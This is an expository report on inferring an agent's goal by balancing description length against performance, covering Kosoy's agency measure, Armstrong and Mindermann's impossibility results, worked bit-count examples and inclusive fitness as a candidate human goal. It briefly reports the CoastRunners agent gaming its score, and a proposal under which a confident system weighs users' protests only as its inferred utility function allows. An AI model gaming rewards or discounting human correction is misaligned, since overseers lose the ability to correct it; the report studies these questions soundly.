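# When simplicity-weighted goal inference picks a simple but unintended goal

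## How a goal is inferred from simplicity and performance

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists do a form of it when they infer people's preferences from their purchases. In AI research it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, and its most ambitious use is value learning, in which an AI system works out what people value and then acts on it. Behaviour alone fits far too many goals, so some proposals choose the goal that best balances a short description with high performance by the agent. This report calls that approach simplicity-weighted goal inference. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has probably developed the most detailed version.

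One objection to this method is that its preference for short goals might lead to the wrong one. People eat, avoid danger, find partners and look after their children. "Spread your genes" is a short description of a goal that all of this serves, but hardly anyone would say that is what they care about. The method might still infer that goal, or pleasure, or the approval of other people. For an AI system that learned from grades, it might infer "get high grades" when the developers wanted something else.

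That objection contains two complaints that need separate answers. An inferred goal is unintended if it differs from the one the method's users hoped to find, and false if the agent does not pursue it. If a person lives for applause, an AI system that inferred this goal would be correct, but it might still have missed what the person would want when calmer.

### Why infer goals at all

The usual way to give an AI system a goal is to write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Such rules go wrong in ways their designers don't foresee. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent never finished the course because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles. The system might do better to infer its goal from human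 behaviour. It could instead copy the behaviour, but then it would do no better than the human and would have little guidance in situations the human never faced. A goal still applies in new situations, and it is usually much shorter to describe than the behaviour it produces.

*What is ambitious value learning?* considers whether, in the strongest form of this plan, a system with unlimited data and computing power could infer a utility function good enough to solve the specification problem. This is the problem of correctly stating what the system should do.

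Goal inference can also be applied to AI systems. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that goal-directedness is critical to many concerns about harm from AI. Their measure, adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, can test a system against a utility function, or a class of them, that the investigator supplies. Kosoy's measure ranges over every computable utility function, so it needs a way to exclude absurd ones.

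### Why fit alone fails

A policy is a complete rule for what an agent would do after every possible history of observations, including histories that never happen. A utility function gives each possible course of events a number, higher for what the agent wants more. Every policy is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 to every course of events in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to all others. By this standard, even a stone perfectly maximises a utility function. Every policy is also optimal for the function that gives every course of events the same number, because all policies score equally on it.

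Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one natural form of Occam's razor, choosing the simplest explanation that fits the agent's behavior, does not reliably identify its goal. They split the agent into two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, laziness and bias. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They measure simplicity by description length $K$ (also known as Kolmogorov complexity), the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies an object. They assume the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result.

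Three absurd pairs then explain any policy at all:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what $\pi$ does, and its planner grabs the largest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, and its planner seeks out the lowest reward it can find.

All three absurd pairs are short for the same reason. A program that contains the true pair can compute $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code can build any of the absurd pairs from $\pi$. The absurd pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer than any pair that produces $\pi$, including the true one. Reversing signs produces another short pair. If we replace $R$ with $-R$ in the true pair and have the planner reverse the sign of its input, the behaviour stays the same and the length hardly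 changes. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person who pursues a goal sensibly from one who wants the opposite and consistently acts against that goal.

These results are theorems that hold for any programming language in which operations such as "apply the planner" and "reverse the sign" are short. The condition is needed because one could rig a language so that a single symbol stood for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain the exact size of every human bias. In anchoring experiments, for example, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such differences. The claim that the true pair is longer is a plausible conjecture, but the problem does not depend on it, because simplicity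 cannot be used to pick out the true pair even if the absurd ones are only equally short.

A wrong choice could also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, however a system acts without knowing the reward, some reward that fits the human's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. They conclude that goal inference needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that can't be learned from observation.

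### Kosoy's agency measure

Kosoy thinks behaviour can reveal a goal after all. Her proposal, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, leaves no free choice of planner. It demands that the agent be good at achieving the goal, and hard to match at it. With the agent's beliefs fixed, the measure for a policy $\pi$ is

$$g_0(\pi)=\sup_U\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\;E_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,E_{\zeta\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U)\Big).$$

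Here $\zeta$ stands for the agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. Kosoy uses the Solomonoff prior, which assigns probability to all computable worlds, with more for those with shorter programs. The score of a candidate goal $U$ depends on how much utility $\pi$ achieves in expectation under those beliefs. The number of performance bits is the length of the shortest program for any policy $\pi'$ that achieves at least as much, and it measures how hard it is to match the agent at this goal. The score is the number of performance bits minus the description length of $U$. The inferred goal is the $U$ with the highest score, or any that come close.

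Subtracting description length from performance bits leaves the contrived function with a score near zero. Suppose the shortest program for $\pi$ is 50,000 bits long. Only a policy that behaves like $\pi$ can match it at behaving like $\pi$, so the contrived function gets 50,000 performance bits. But its description contains the whole policy, so it is also about 50,000 bits long. The constant function gets almost no performance bits because every policy, even the shortest, matches the agent at it. The reversed goal normally gets almost none either, because an agent that is good at $U$ is bad at $-U$, and some very short policy, such as doing nothing, will do at least as well. By contrast, a goal that takes 500 bits to describe and a 20,000-bit policy to match scores 19,500.

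The absurd readings are all ruled out, but this does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because requiring the agent to be good at its goal is itself an assumption about the agent's rationality. Kosoy suggests that this one weak assumption may be enough.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* uses a related idea, comparing the complexity of an agent's behaviour with that of the simplest utility function it already optimises. Choosing goals by the difference between those two lengths alone would select the constant function, since every policy optimises it and it takes almost no bits to write. Kosoy's first term avoids this by replacing the length of the agent's own policy with that of the shortest policy that does at least as well. Since $\pi$ does as well as itself, this term can never exceed $K(\pi)$. The final score can be read as the number of bits in the agent's description that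 contribute to its pursuit of a goal, though the score stays low wherever a short program can plan well for $U$.

In a variant, the first term is a probability on a logarithmic scale:

$$-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[E_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ge E_{\zeta\pi}[U]\big]\;-\;K(U).$$

The variant measures how often a policy drawn at random from a simplicity prior $\xi$ does as well as the agent. The prior gives a policy of length $K$ a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$. If one draw in a million does as well, the goal gets about 20 performance bits. The shortest adequate policy alone contributes about $2^{-K}$ to the probability of success, so the variant's score is never higher than the original's, up to a constant. It is lower if a great many longer policies also do as well. Kosoy slightly prefers the original and lists as an open problem whether the two always agree to within a constant. The variant is attractive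 because its scores convert to odds, so a goal ten bits ahead of its rival is about a thousand times as probable.

The prior over policies has to favour simplicity, or the contrived function wins again. If the prior were uniform over sequences of actions instead, an agent that makes a million yes-or-no choices would score a million bits under the contrived function for acting exactly as it does. If its policy took only half a million bits to describe, the contrived function would win by half a million bits.

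The full version of the measure infers the agent's beliefs as well as its goal, by searching over pairs of a utility function and a set of beliefs and subtracting their joint length. This is harder because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behavior. A man who throws salt over his shoulder may want good luck and think that salt brings it, or he may just enjoy throwing salt. Kosoy notes that some changes to beliefs and goals together leave the decision problem unchanged. If an agent cares twice as much about an outcome and thinks it half as likely, its choices stay the same, so at best we can recover only the product of utility and probability.

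Even when an agent's beliefs are fixed and it acts optimally, its behaviour does not fully determine its goal. Kosoy once conjectured that two utility functions with the same optimal policy must agree locally, up to a change of scale. A reader's question led her to a counterexample, which sets the agent's utility function to zero everywhere after some action that the agent never takes. The old policy is still optimal, but the two functions disagree about everything beyond that action. She has suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

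### Comparing two goals

Suppose two candidates remain, a shorter goal $S$ and a longer goal $L$. Write $P$ for performance bits. The longer goal has the higher score if $P(L)-K(L)>P(S)-K(S)$, and rearranging gives

$$P(L)-P(S)\;>\;K(L)-K(S).$$

A longer goal beats a shorter one only if its lead in performance bits exceeds its extra description length.

$L$'s lead over $S$ in performance bits is limited, because no goal can earn more than $K(\pi)$. Suppose the agent's policy is a million bits long, and $S$ is 1,000 bits long and earns 990,000. Then $L$ can lead by at most 10,000 bits, so if it is longer than 11,000 bits it loses to $S$, even if every detail of the agent's behaviour serves it. Narrow wins mean little, because switching to another programming language changes each of the four lengths in the comparison by up to some constant, which can turn a small lead into a small deficit.

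The lead has to come mostly from conflict cases, situations in which different actions are best for the two goals. How much a conflict case counts depends on how good the agent is. If the agent is optimal for $L$, a policy that matches it has to get right every conflict case the agent considers possible, however unlikely. If the agent is wasteful, a simpler policy can match it while ignoring the improbable conflict cases, because it can make up the loss by wasting less elsewhere. Humans fall well short of optimal for any goal one might plausibly attribute to them, so conflict cases that people think unlikely may do very little to distinguish two human goals.

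Some goals are short because they name a signal or process without spelling out what it contains. "Run the trains by whatever timetable hangs in this station" is a pointer goal of this kind, and it takes only a few words however long the timetable is. A goal that spelled out the timetable would be far longer, but it would recommend the same actions until someone posted a timetable with a misprint, which would be the first conflict case. Much of the worry about simplicity concerns pointer goals, such as "do whatever earns approval" and "do whatever raises the grade".

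Value learning usually aims to learn a person's reflective values, meaning what that person would endorse wanting after informed and careful thought. These can differ sharply from any goal that the person's behaviour happens to serve. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks readers whether they would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread their genes as efficiently as possible, which few people would want. Nobody knows how long a description of someone's reflective values would be, though writing them out in full would presumably take a very long one. One could instead point to them with "whatever this person would endorse after careful thought", but a program would still have to specify which person, and what counts as careful thought.

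### Computational Superimitation and the objection

Kosoy needs the measure for an alignment proposal that she first called PreDCA (for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then Physicalist Superimitation, and now Computational Superimitation. Superimitating an agent means taking its policy and pursuing the same goals much more effectively. The proposal is still informal. An AI system would consider many hypotheses about the universe and, within each, look for running programs that score high as agents. It would identify its user as the agent that was in a tight causal loop with it early in its history, when each quickly observed what the other did. It would discard any hypothesis that contained no user or more than one. It would then infer the user's utility function from the user as they were before the system began to influence them, so that it had nothing to gain by changing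 the user into someone easier to please. It would choose the policy with the highest expected utility by that function. Kosoy acknowledges that a system confident in its inference would defer to its users only as far as the inferred function required. If that function were wrong, the system would still give the users' protests only as much weight as the function assigned them.

In this setting, a preference for short goals is useful for excluding people's mistakes and biases. Writing these into a goal takes extra bits, so a short goal should leave them out. The objection is that the same preference may also leave out much of what people care about.

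Its strongest form starts from the fact that survival and competence serve almost any goal. People who want to paint, have grandchildren or become famous all need to see, walk, talk, stay out of traffic, keep a few friends and plan for next month. These abilities plausibly account for most of the length of a human policy's description. A policy would need nearly all of them to match a human at spreading genes, or to match the same human at living by their reflective values. The two goals would then have similar performance bits, and description length would decide between them. Spreading genes can be described in a paragraph of biology, while the human's reflective values may take volumes.

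The argument could fail at the step from "similar" to "too similar". A one per cent lead in performance bits is very large if the policy is a billion bits long, and more than enough to outweigh the difference in length if the reflective values take only a million more bits to write than the short goal. To support the objection, a critic has to estimate both sides of the inequality for a particular agent and pair of goals, because the existence of shared machinery doesn't establish either number.

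No one seems to have published the objection in this exact form, but parts of it are in print. *Agency is not a natural kind* contains a version of the length gap. It describes human behaviour as a bundle of evolved and learned heuristics that approximates inclusive fitness. Written as a utility function, the bundle would be at least about as complex as the human genome, and in marginal cases it would not be a consistent utility function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann come closest to stating the objection. They discuss theories that explain human biases as an efficient use of limited thinking in an ancestral environment, and they object that this treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". They make this remark in passing, about a different method, and do not argue for it. Kosoy defends applying her measure to humans against a related objection,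 that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions.

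## A worked example: one hundred choices and two candidate goals

For a small enough agent, we can work out exactly how many performance bits each goal gets. Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It has a complex goal, $R$, under which each question has one best answer, and it always gives that answer. A simpler goal, $S$, has the same best answer as $R$ for 90 of the questions and the opposite one for the other ten, which are the conflict cases. Under either goal, the utility of a set of answers is the number that fit the goal, so the agent gets 100 on $R$ and 90 on $S$. All questions count equally, so the example leaves out the case of a single choice with very high stakes.

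Performance bits measure how hard it is to match the agent. The easiest comparison to calculate is with policies that answer every question by flipping a fair coin.

### Counting with coin flips

There are $2^{100}$ equally likely ways for the coins to land. Only one of them fits $R$ on every question, so the chance of matching the agent at $R$ is $2^{-100}$, which gives $R$ 100 performance bits.

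Matching the agent at $S$ is easier, because the coins only have to agree with $S$ on 90 questions or more. They may go wrong on none, on one, and so on up to ten, and the number of ways to do that is

$$N=\sum_{j=0}^{10}\binom{100}{j}\approx 1.94\times 10^{13}.$$

The chance of success is $N/2^{100}$, so $S$ earns

$$100-\log_2 N\approx 100-44.1=55.9$$

performance bits. $R$ leads by about 44 bits, and $S$ has the higher score only if its description is more than about 44 bits shorter.

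Suppose $S$ takes 10 bits to describe and $R$ takes 50. Then $S$ scores 45.9 and $R$ scores 50, so $R$ wins. If $R$ takes 60 bits, its score drops to 40 and $S$ wins. *PreDCA*, an outline of the early version of Kosoy's alignment proposal, turns such scores into odds. The ten extra bits change the odds from about 18 to 1 for $R$ to about 58 to 1 for $S$.

The same sum gives the results for other numbers of questions and conflict cases:

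| Questions | Conflict cases | Performance bits for $R$ | Performance bits for $S$ | Lead of $R$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 55.9 | 44.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 990.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 922.2 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 535.4 | 464.6 |

If we ask ten times as many questions but keep the same ten conflict cases, the lead less than doubles. It grows more than tenfold, to about 465 bits, if one in ten of those questions is a conflict case.

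The lead is the number of bits it takes to list the exceptions to $S$. With at most one exception among 100 questions, there are 101 possibilities, so the lead is $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits. $R$ beats $S$ if its extra length is less than the lead. A single exception takes few bits to list even in a very long record, but if exceptions keep occurring, the list gets longer as the record grows. With conflict in a tenth of the questions, each further question adds about 0.47 bits to the lead in the long run.

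The true goal $R$ therefore overtakes the simple goal $S$ much sooner when conflict cases occur at a steady rate than when they are rare. Suppose $R$ is 500 bits longer than $S$. If one question in ten is a conflict case, $R$ overtakes $S$ after about 1,075 questions. If there is only ever one conflict case, it takes about $2^{500}$ questions. Anyone who expects a short goal to beat people's reflective values is in effect assuming that the two seldom call for different actions.

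The conflict cases count for less when the agent makes mistakes. If the agent gets five of the 90 questions on which $R$ and $S$ agree wrong, it scores 95 on $R$ and 85 on $S$. $R$ then has 73.8 performance bits and $S$ has 41.9. The agent still follows $R$ in all ten conflict cases, but $R$'s lead has fallen from 44.1 bits to 31.8.

Another candidate is the goal "$S$, except on these ten questions". The agent fits it perfectly, so it gets 100 performance bits, but its description is about 44 bits longer than that of $S$, plus a few bits to say that exceptions follow. The extra length slightly outweighs its lead in performance bits, so it ends up a few bits behind $S$. When $S$ beats $R$ comfortably, the runner-up may therefore be a goal that lists the agent's departures from $S$ without explaining them.

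### Why coin flips are the wrong comparison

The coin-flip version is easy to calculate but gives absurd results for simple behaviour. If we ask a stone the 100 questions and count its silence as "no", the goal "always answer no" gets 100 performance bits, because only one sequence of coin flips produces 100 noes. Describing that goal takes perhaps five bits, so the stone scores about 95, much more than the agent that followed $R$.

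Coin flips are also the uniform prior under which the contrived goal of copying the agent can win. A comment under *PreDCA* argues that with more than two options, the copying goal's score rises with every choice, because each copied action adds one symbol to the goal but makes a random match $N$ times rarer. This seems to treat a symbol as a single bit. Naming one of $N$ options takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so for a plain list of actions the added length cancels the gain. The comment's remedy, a simplicity prior over policies, is still the right one. "Always answer no" is one of the shortest policies, so under that prior the stone gets almost no credit for it.

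### A limit on every score

Kosoy's preferred measure replaces the coin flips with the length of the shortest program that matches the agent. This definition implies a limit on the scores.

Suppose there is a planner of length $c$ that can match the agent at any goal it is given. In other words, if we feed it a description of $U$, it produces a policy that achieves at least as much $U$ as the agent does. Joining the planner to the shortest description of $U$ gives a complete program for a matching policy, so

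$$\min_{\pi'\text{ matches at }U}K(\pi')\;\le\;K(U)+c.$$

(The few bits needed to join the two programs are part of $c$.) Subtracting the description length of the goal from both sides gives

$$\text{score}(U)\;\le\;K(U)+c-K(U)=c.$$

No goal can score above $c$, however complex it is and however well the agent pursues it.

This changes the penalty for a complex goal. In the coin-flip version, every extra bit of description counted against $R$, which had to make up the difference in the conflict cases. Here, a policy that competently pursues a longer goal also takes longer to describe, and in this measure that extra length can offset the penalty. If $R$ takes 4,000 more bits to describe than $S$, a policy that pursues $R$ may also take 4,000 more bits, in which case the two differences cancel.

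$S$ can then score lower than $R$ even though it is much shorter. Suppose there are 100,000 questions and the two goals conflict on a tenth of them. $S$ takes 1,000 bits to write, $R$ takes 5,000, and the planner takes 800. If there is no shortcut to perfect performance on $R$, matching the agent's performance on $R$ takes 5,800 bits, so $R$ scores 5,800 minus 5,000, or 800. Now suppose that "yes" is the right answer under $S$ except on one question in twelve, picked out by an intricate rule. Always answering "yes" is then right under $S$ on nearly 92 per cent of the questions, which is at least as good as the agent's 90 per cent. If that policy takes ten bits to write, $S$ scores 10 minus 1,000, or −990. The agent's performance on $S$ is too easy to match to count as evidence that it was pursuing $S$.

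The extra length of $R$ is fully offset only if no policy shorter than the planner joined to $R$ matches the agent's performance on $R$. When conflict cases are rare, such a policy usually exists. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with a single conflict case, if $R$ is 500 bits longer than $S$, the policy "follow $S$, except on question 617" performs perfectly on $R$ and is only about ten bits longer than following $S$. It is therefore roughly 490 bits shorter than the planner joined to $R$, so the score of $R$ falls from $c$ to about $c-490$, while $S$ may still score $c$. So rare conflict cases still favor the simple goal when programs replace coin flips.

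Under coin flips, any steady rate of conflict was enough for $R$ to win eventually. Under program length, the conflict cases must also be varied enough that no rule much shorter than $R$ would get them right. If they fall on every tenth question, for example, the rule "follow $S$, but give the opposite answer every tenth time" covers all of them, and its length is the same for a million conflict cases as for a hundred.

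Real conflict cases are probably much more varied than this, and a policy also includes what the agent would do after histories that never happen. A list of exceptions would have to cover everything the agent thinks might happen, at least to the extent that this affects its performance. That list could be vastly longer than the exceptions anyone has seen.

### Strong optimisers with low scores

The same limit is a problem when the measure is used to test for agency. No goal scores above $c$, so the agent as a whole can't either. An extremely capable agent that runs on a short, general planning program would get a low score.

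*Goals and short descriptions* gives a reason to expect this. Most lookup tables, which store a separate action for every situation, have no description much shorter than themselves. A policy produced by reinforcement learning can be described briefly as a training algorithm plus a procedure for computing rewards. Goal-directed policies therefore tend to have shorter descriptions than arbitrary ones, and a policy with a short description can't score high on Kosoy's measure.

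A reader worked this out in a comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme. The argument starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. No computer can run AIXI, and its score on Kosoy's measure is infinite because no program can match it. But a program can approximate AIXI for some utility function $\hat U$, with a setting $n$ that controls how good the approximation is. The program's length is $C+K(\hat U)+K(n)$, where $C$ is the length of the general algorithm.

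A very large $n$ can have a short description. The commenter sets $n=A(k,k)$, where $A$ is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that $A(4,2)$ has 19,729 digits. Specifying $k$ takes only about $\log k$ bits, so a few bits can specify an enormous amount of planning.

Let $\bar U$ be the goal on which this agent scores highest. There are two cases:

- If $\bar U$ is at most $C$ bits shorter than $\hat U$, the agent's own program serves as the matching policy. It is longer than $\bar U$ by at most $2C+\log k$.
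- If $\bar U$ is shorter than that, the same algorithm aimed at $\bar U$ should do at least as well at $\bar U$ as an agent aimed at something else. That program is longer than $\bar U$ by at most $C+\log k$.

Either way, the score is at most $2C+\log k$. If the algorithm takes 2,000 bits and $k$ is 1,000, this bound is about 4,010 bits, whether the agent's goal takes a hundred bits to describe or a hundred million. The commenter calls the argument heuristic because the assumption it makes when $\bar U$ is much shorter won't hold for every goal. I expect the exceptions to be peculiar, but the argument doesn't prove that.

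Kosoy agreed that the point was important and replied that this is why she expects the version with unlimited computing power to be only a toy model. A more realistic measure would replace $K$ with a kind of complexity that also counts the computation required.

Some computable policies do escape a low limit, because the Solomonoff prior, which the measure uses to judge performance, is uncomputable. In another exchange under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reply evidently by Kosoy points out that a planner can approximate the prior if it knows some bits of Chaitin's constant, a number whose digits encode which programs halt. Those bits add to the planner's length. An agent could therefore get a high score by storing many of them and using them to plan slightly better than any shorter program could. Storing these bits has little to do with what makes people or AI systems capable.

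### When competence costs computation

Kosoy had already defined a complexity measure of the kind she mentions in her reply. It starts with a program's length and adds the memory the program uses and the logarithm of the time it takes, both in preparing a policy and in running it, with an adjustable weight on each added term. The logarithm puts search and storage on the same scale. Trying every string of $n$ bits takes about $2^n$ steps, which adds about $n$ bits to the total, roughly the same as storing the right string in the program.

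The short planner is no longer cheap under this measure. If it needs $T$ steps to match the agent at $U$, then, at a price of one bit per doubling of time and leaving aside memory and the cost of evaluating $U$, the limit becomes

$$\text{score}(U)\;\le\;c+\log_2 T.$$

If the only short way to match the agent is to search through $2^{300}$ plans, the limit rises by 300 bits. The agent itself might instead rely on a large store of learned habits and rules of thumb, as people presumably do. The measure would then count whichever takes fewer bits to reproduce, the store or the search. The Ackermann trick fails because the logarithm of an Ackermann number is still enormous.

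That fixes the measure as a test of agency, but it does less to settle which of two goals an agent has. Doubling the computing time adds only one bit, so if pursuing $R$ well takes a thousand times as much computation as pursuing $S$, $R$ gains about ten bits. If the same perception, memory and planning serve both goals, the computation they require raises both scores without favoring either. Computing time would let a long goal outscore a short one only if getting the conflict cases right took enormously more computation than getting everything else right.

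The measure also adds bits for the computation needed to evaluate the goal. This could matter for pointer goals, which may be short to state but slow to evaluate. For example, a program might have to simulate a person's thinking to evaluate "whatever this person would endorse after careful thought". But a simulation of $10^{25}$ steps would add only about 83 bits at the same rate.

Kosoy would prefer to base the final measure on what she calls a frugal universal prior, which would keep the Solomonoff prior's preference for simple hypotheses while making computation feasible. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she describes Ali Cataltepe's work on time complexity in string machines as a rather elegant way to account for time. She also says the related problem of finding "frugal compositional languages" is still very much open.

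### Evidence that builds up choice by choice

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning evaluates a candidate goal by how probable the agent's choices would be if it had that goal, rather than by how hard the agent is to match. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original Bayesian method, by Ramachandran and Amir, in which every observed choice updates a prior over reward functions. The usual assumption is that the agent chooses an action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the expected long-term reward after taking $a$. A high $\beta$ means the agent rarely makes mistakes. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes $\beta$ as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

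The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. To compare two goals we need only the ratio of those products, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes, together with the prior. In the example, let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives the answer that fits its goal. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{answers}\mid R)}{\Pr(\text{answers}\mid S)}=\frac{p^{100}}{p^{90}(1-p)^{10}}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{10}.$$

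The 90 questions on which the goals agree don't change the odds between them. If $p$ is 0.9, each conflict case multiplies the odds for $R$ by nine, which is about 3.2 bits of evidence. The ten together supply 31.7 bits, and would supply the same in a record of 1,000 questions. With a simplicity prior over goals, an $R$ that is 500 bits longer than $S$ overtakes it after 158 conflict cases. Many papers don't penalise length. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, uses a uniform prior, though it allows for others.

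The likelihood method is closer to the coin-flip calculation than it looks. If we choose the value of $p$ that best fits each goal, which is 1 for $R$ and 0.9 for $S$, $R$ leads by 46.9 bits, compared with 44.1 for coin flips. Both methods differ much more from the one based on program length.

The difference between the methods is clearest when an agent makes the same choice repeatedly. Suppose an official turns down the same bribe a thousand times, and the two candidate goals are getting rich and a longer goal that includes honesty. At $p=0.9$, the likelihood method counts about 3,170 bits of evidence against getting rich, because it treats each refusal as new evidence. This requires the expert's choices to be independent once the value of each action is fixed, an assumption that *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. Under program length, "refuse that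 bribe" is a single short instruction, whose length is the same for one refusal as for a thousand. Kosoy's measure takes the agent's whole policy as given, so it can also count bribes that the official would refuse but that nobody has offered.

Which treatment is better depends on why the agent departs from the simple goal. Suppose a shopper wants the best value for money but habitually picks whatever is at eye level. The likelihood model allows for random slips but not for habits, so after enough shopping trips it will favour a longer goal that includes wanting things at eye level. Under program length, the habit adds about as much to the description of that longer goal as it adds to the policy needed to do as well as the shopper at that goal. The two goals therefore score about the same however many trips we observe, unless a much simpler policy gets equally good value for money. The length-based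 rule is less likely to treat a repeated error as a value, but for the same reason it gives less weight to repeated choices that do reflect a value.

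## Inclusive genetic fitness as the inferred human goal

In the worked example, we knew the length of both goals and the cases where they conflicted. We know neither for a real person, so to test the objection we have to pick a short goal and estimate its length and how hard it is to match people's performance at it. Inclusive genetic fitness is an obvious candidate because biologists routinely describe organisms as if they were maximising it.

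### What inclusive fitness measures

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton extended the measure of fitness beyond an organism's own offspring to include its relatives, because they carry many of the same genes. This helps explain why animals sometimes help others even when doing so harms the helper. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility, Mating Patterns*, give the example of an alarm call. An animal that calls may draw the predator to itself, but the call may save relatives that carry the same genes. Both effects determine whether genes for calling spread.

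Hamilton's rule gives the condition. If helping costs the helper $c$ offspring and gives a relative $b$ extra offspring, genes for helping spread when

$$rb>c,$$

where $r$ is the relatedness of the two, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Giving up one child so that a sister can raise three more passes the test, because 1.5 is more than 1. Doing the same for a cousin fails it, because 0.375 is less than 1.

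An organism's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. A man's ten nephews add to his inclusive fitness only if he helped them to be born or to survive.

### Whether selection produces fitness maximisers

When biologists say that organisms maximise inclusive fitness, they usually mean that organisms behave as if they had that goal. For example, they find it useful to treat a cactus's spines as a strategy for surviving among animals that would eat it, although a cactus has no plans. This claim about behaviour is more relevant here than a claim about motives would be, because Kosoy's measure also depends only on how well a policy serves a goal. If people did behave as if they were maximising fitness, it would be a strong candidate for their inferred goal.

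The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to establish the claim in general. Paternotte (2020) explains in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* that Grafen linked two mathematical descriptions of a population. One tracks how common each gene is, and in the other each organism solves an optimisation problem. The links connect equilibrium in the population to organisms solving that problem. For social behaviour, Grafen then showed that the quantity organisms maximise is approximately inclusive fitness, provided that the effects of different individuals on an organism's fitness add up.

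The value of one organism's help often depends on what others do, as when two hunters can bring down an animal only together. Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset, using an approach similar to Grafen's, found that organisms could be maximising any of many different quantities.

Hamilton's rule seems to offer a shorter argument, because helping spreads exactly when $rb-c$ is positive, as if each animal were choosing whatever raises that number. But this simple form of the rule assumes that costs and benefits are additive. A more general version drops that assumption by replacing $b$ and $c$ with statistical averages over the population, so the quantity an organism appears to maximise can depend on how common helping already is.

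Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens started instead from simple two-player games in which organisms do act as maximisers. When Paternotte applied their method to other games, he concluded that no single function is likely to fit them all, though he still thinks the general approach is useful. Martens (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility*, questions whether the "utility" in the analogy can mean inclusive fitness. Okasha later wrote a book on the subject, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to a review by Wilson, Okasha concludes that no theory guarantees that selection maximises fitness, so anyone who relies on the idea needs empirical evidence.

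That evidence is especially necessary in the human case. Even Grafen's result applies only to populations at equilibrium, and people have changed their surroundings much faster than selection could adapt them.

### How short the goal is

"Spread your genes" takes three words because readers already know what genes and copies are. A program would have to define both and settle several questions that the phrase leaves open.

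Treating inclusive genetic fitness as a goal requires deciding which genes count. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes spread at the expense of others in the same plant. Okasha takes "unity of purpose" to be a condition for treating an organism as an agent, and conflicts like this weaken that unity. The definition must also specify what counts as a copy. A laboratory can copy stretches of a person's DNA billions of times in an afternoon, and the definition should presumably exclude those copies. It also needs a cap or discount on the number of copies. The Solomonoff prior gives some probability to worlds where a single choice leads to unimaginably many copies, so without a limit the expected number could be infinite, leaving no way to compare policies.

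The goal's description is still short compared with that of reflective values. It is a pointer goal, because it refers to "the genes in this body's cells" instead of spelling out about six billion bits of sequence. If the programming language already had words for organisms and cells, a few thousand bits might be enough to specify the goal, though that is a guess.

A more serious difficulty is that the basic version of Kosoy's measure defines a "course of events" as a sequence of the agent's own actions and observations. People don't observe their genes, and most of their descendants are born after they die. Two men could do, see and hear exactly the same things all their lives, although one of them is raising another man's child. A utility function over these sequences has to give both men the same score, so it can't represent inclusive fitness directly. At best, it can estimate how many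 copies of a person's genes would follow from a given sequence.

That estimate needs a model of the world. With unlimited computing power, the model might be a short program that considers all the universes that could produce these observations, favours the simple ones, and counts the genes in each. But the program would need to recognise a gene in any of those universes, however each one was described, and nobody knows how many bits that takes. By contrast, a desire for sweet tastes or warmth is easy to state in terms of observations. Kosoy's later, physicalist version lets goals depend on things beyond the agent's senses, specifically on which computations the universe runs. This probably suits goals about minds better than goals about molecules.

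### How many descendants people leave

*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrial societies don't maximise fitness, because they have few children and many have none. But having fewer children could produce more descendants in the long run, for example if two well-educated children eventually leave more descendants than six poor ones would.

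The evidence is mostly against inclusive genetic fitness as the human goal. Kaplan and Lancaster report that among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, those with more than twelve children had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Children from large families earned less but didn't have fewer children of their own. Men with higher incomes had no more children than other men, although wealth and power consistently go with more children in the available data on preindustrial societies.

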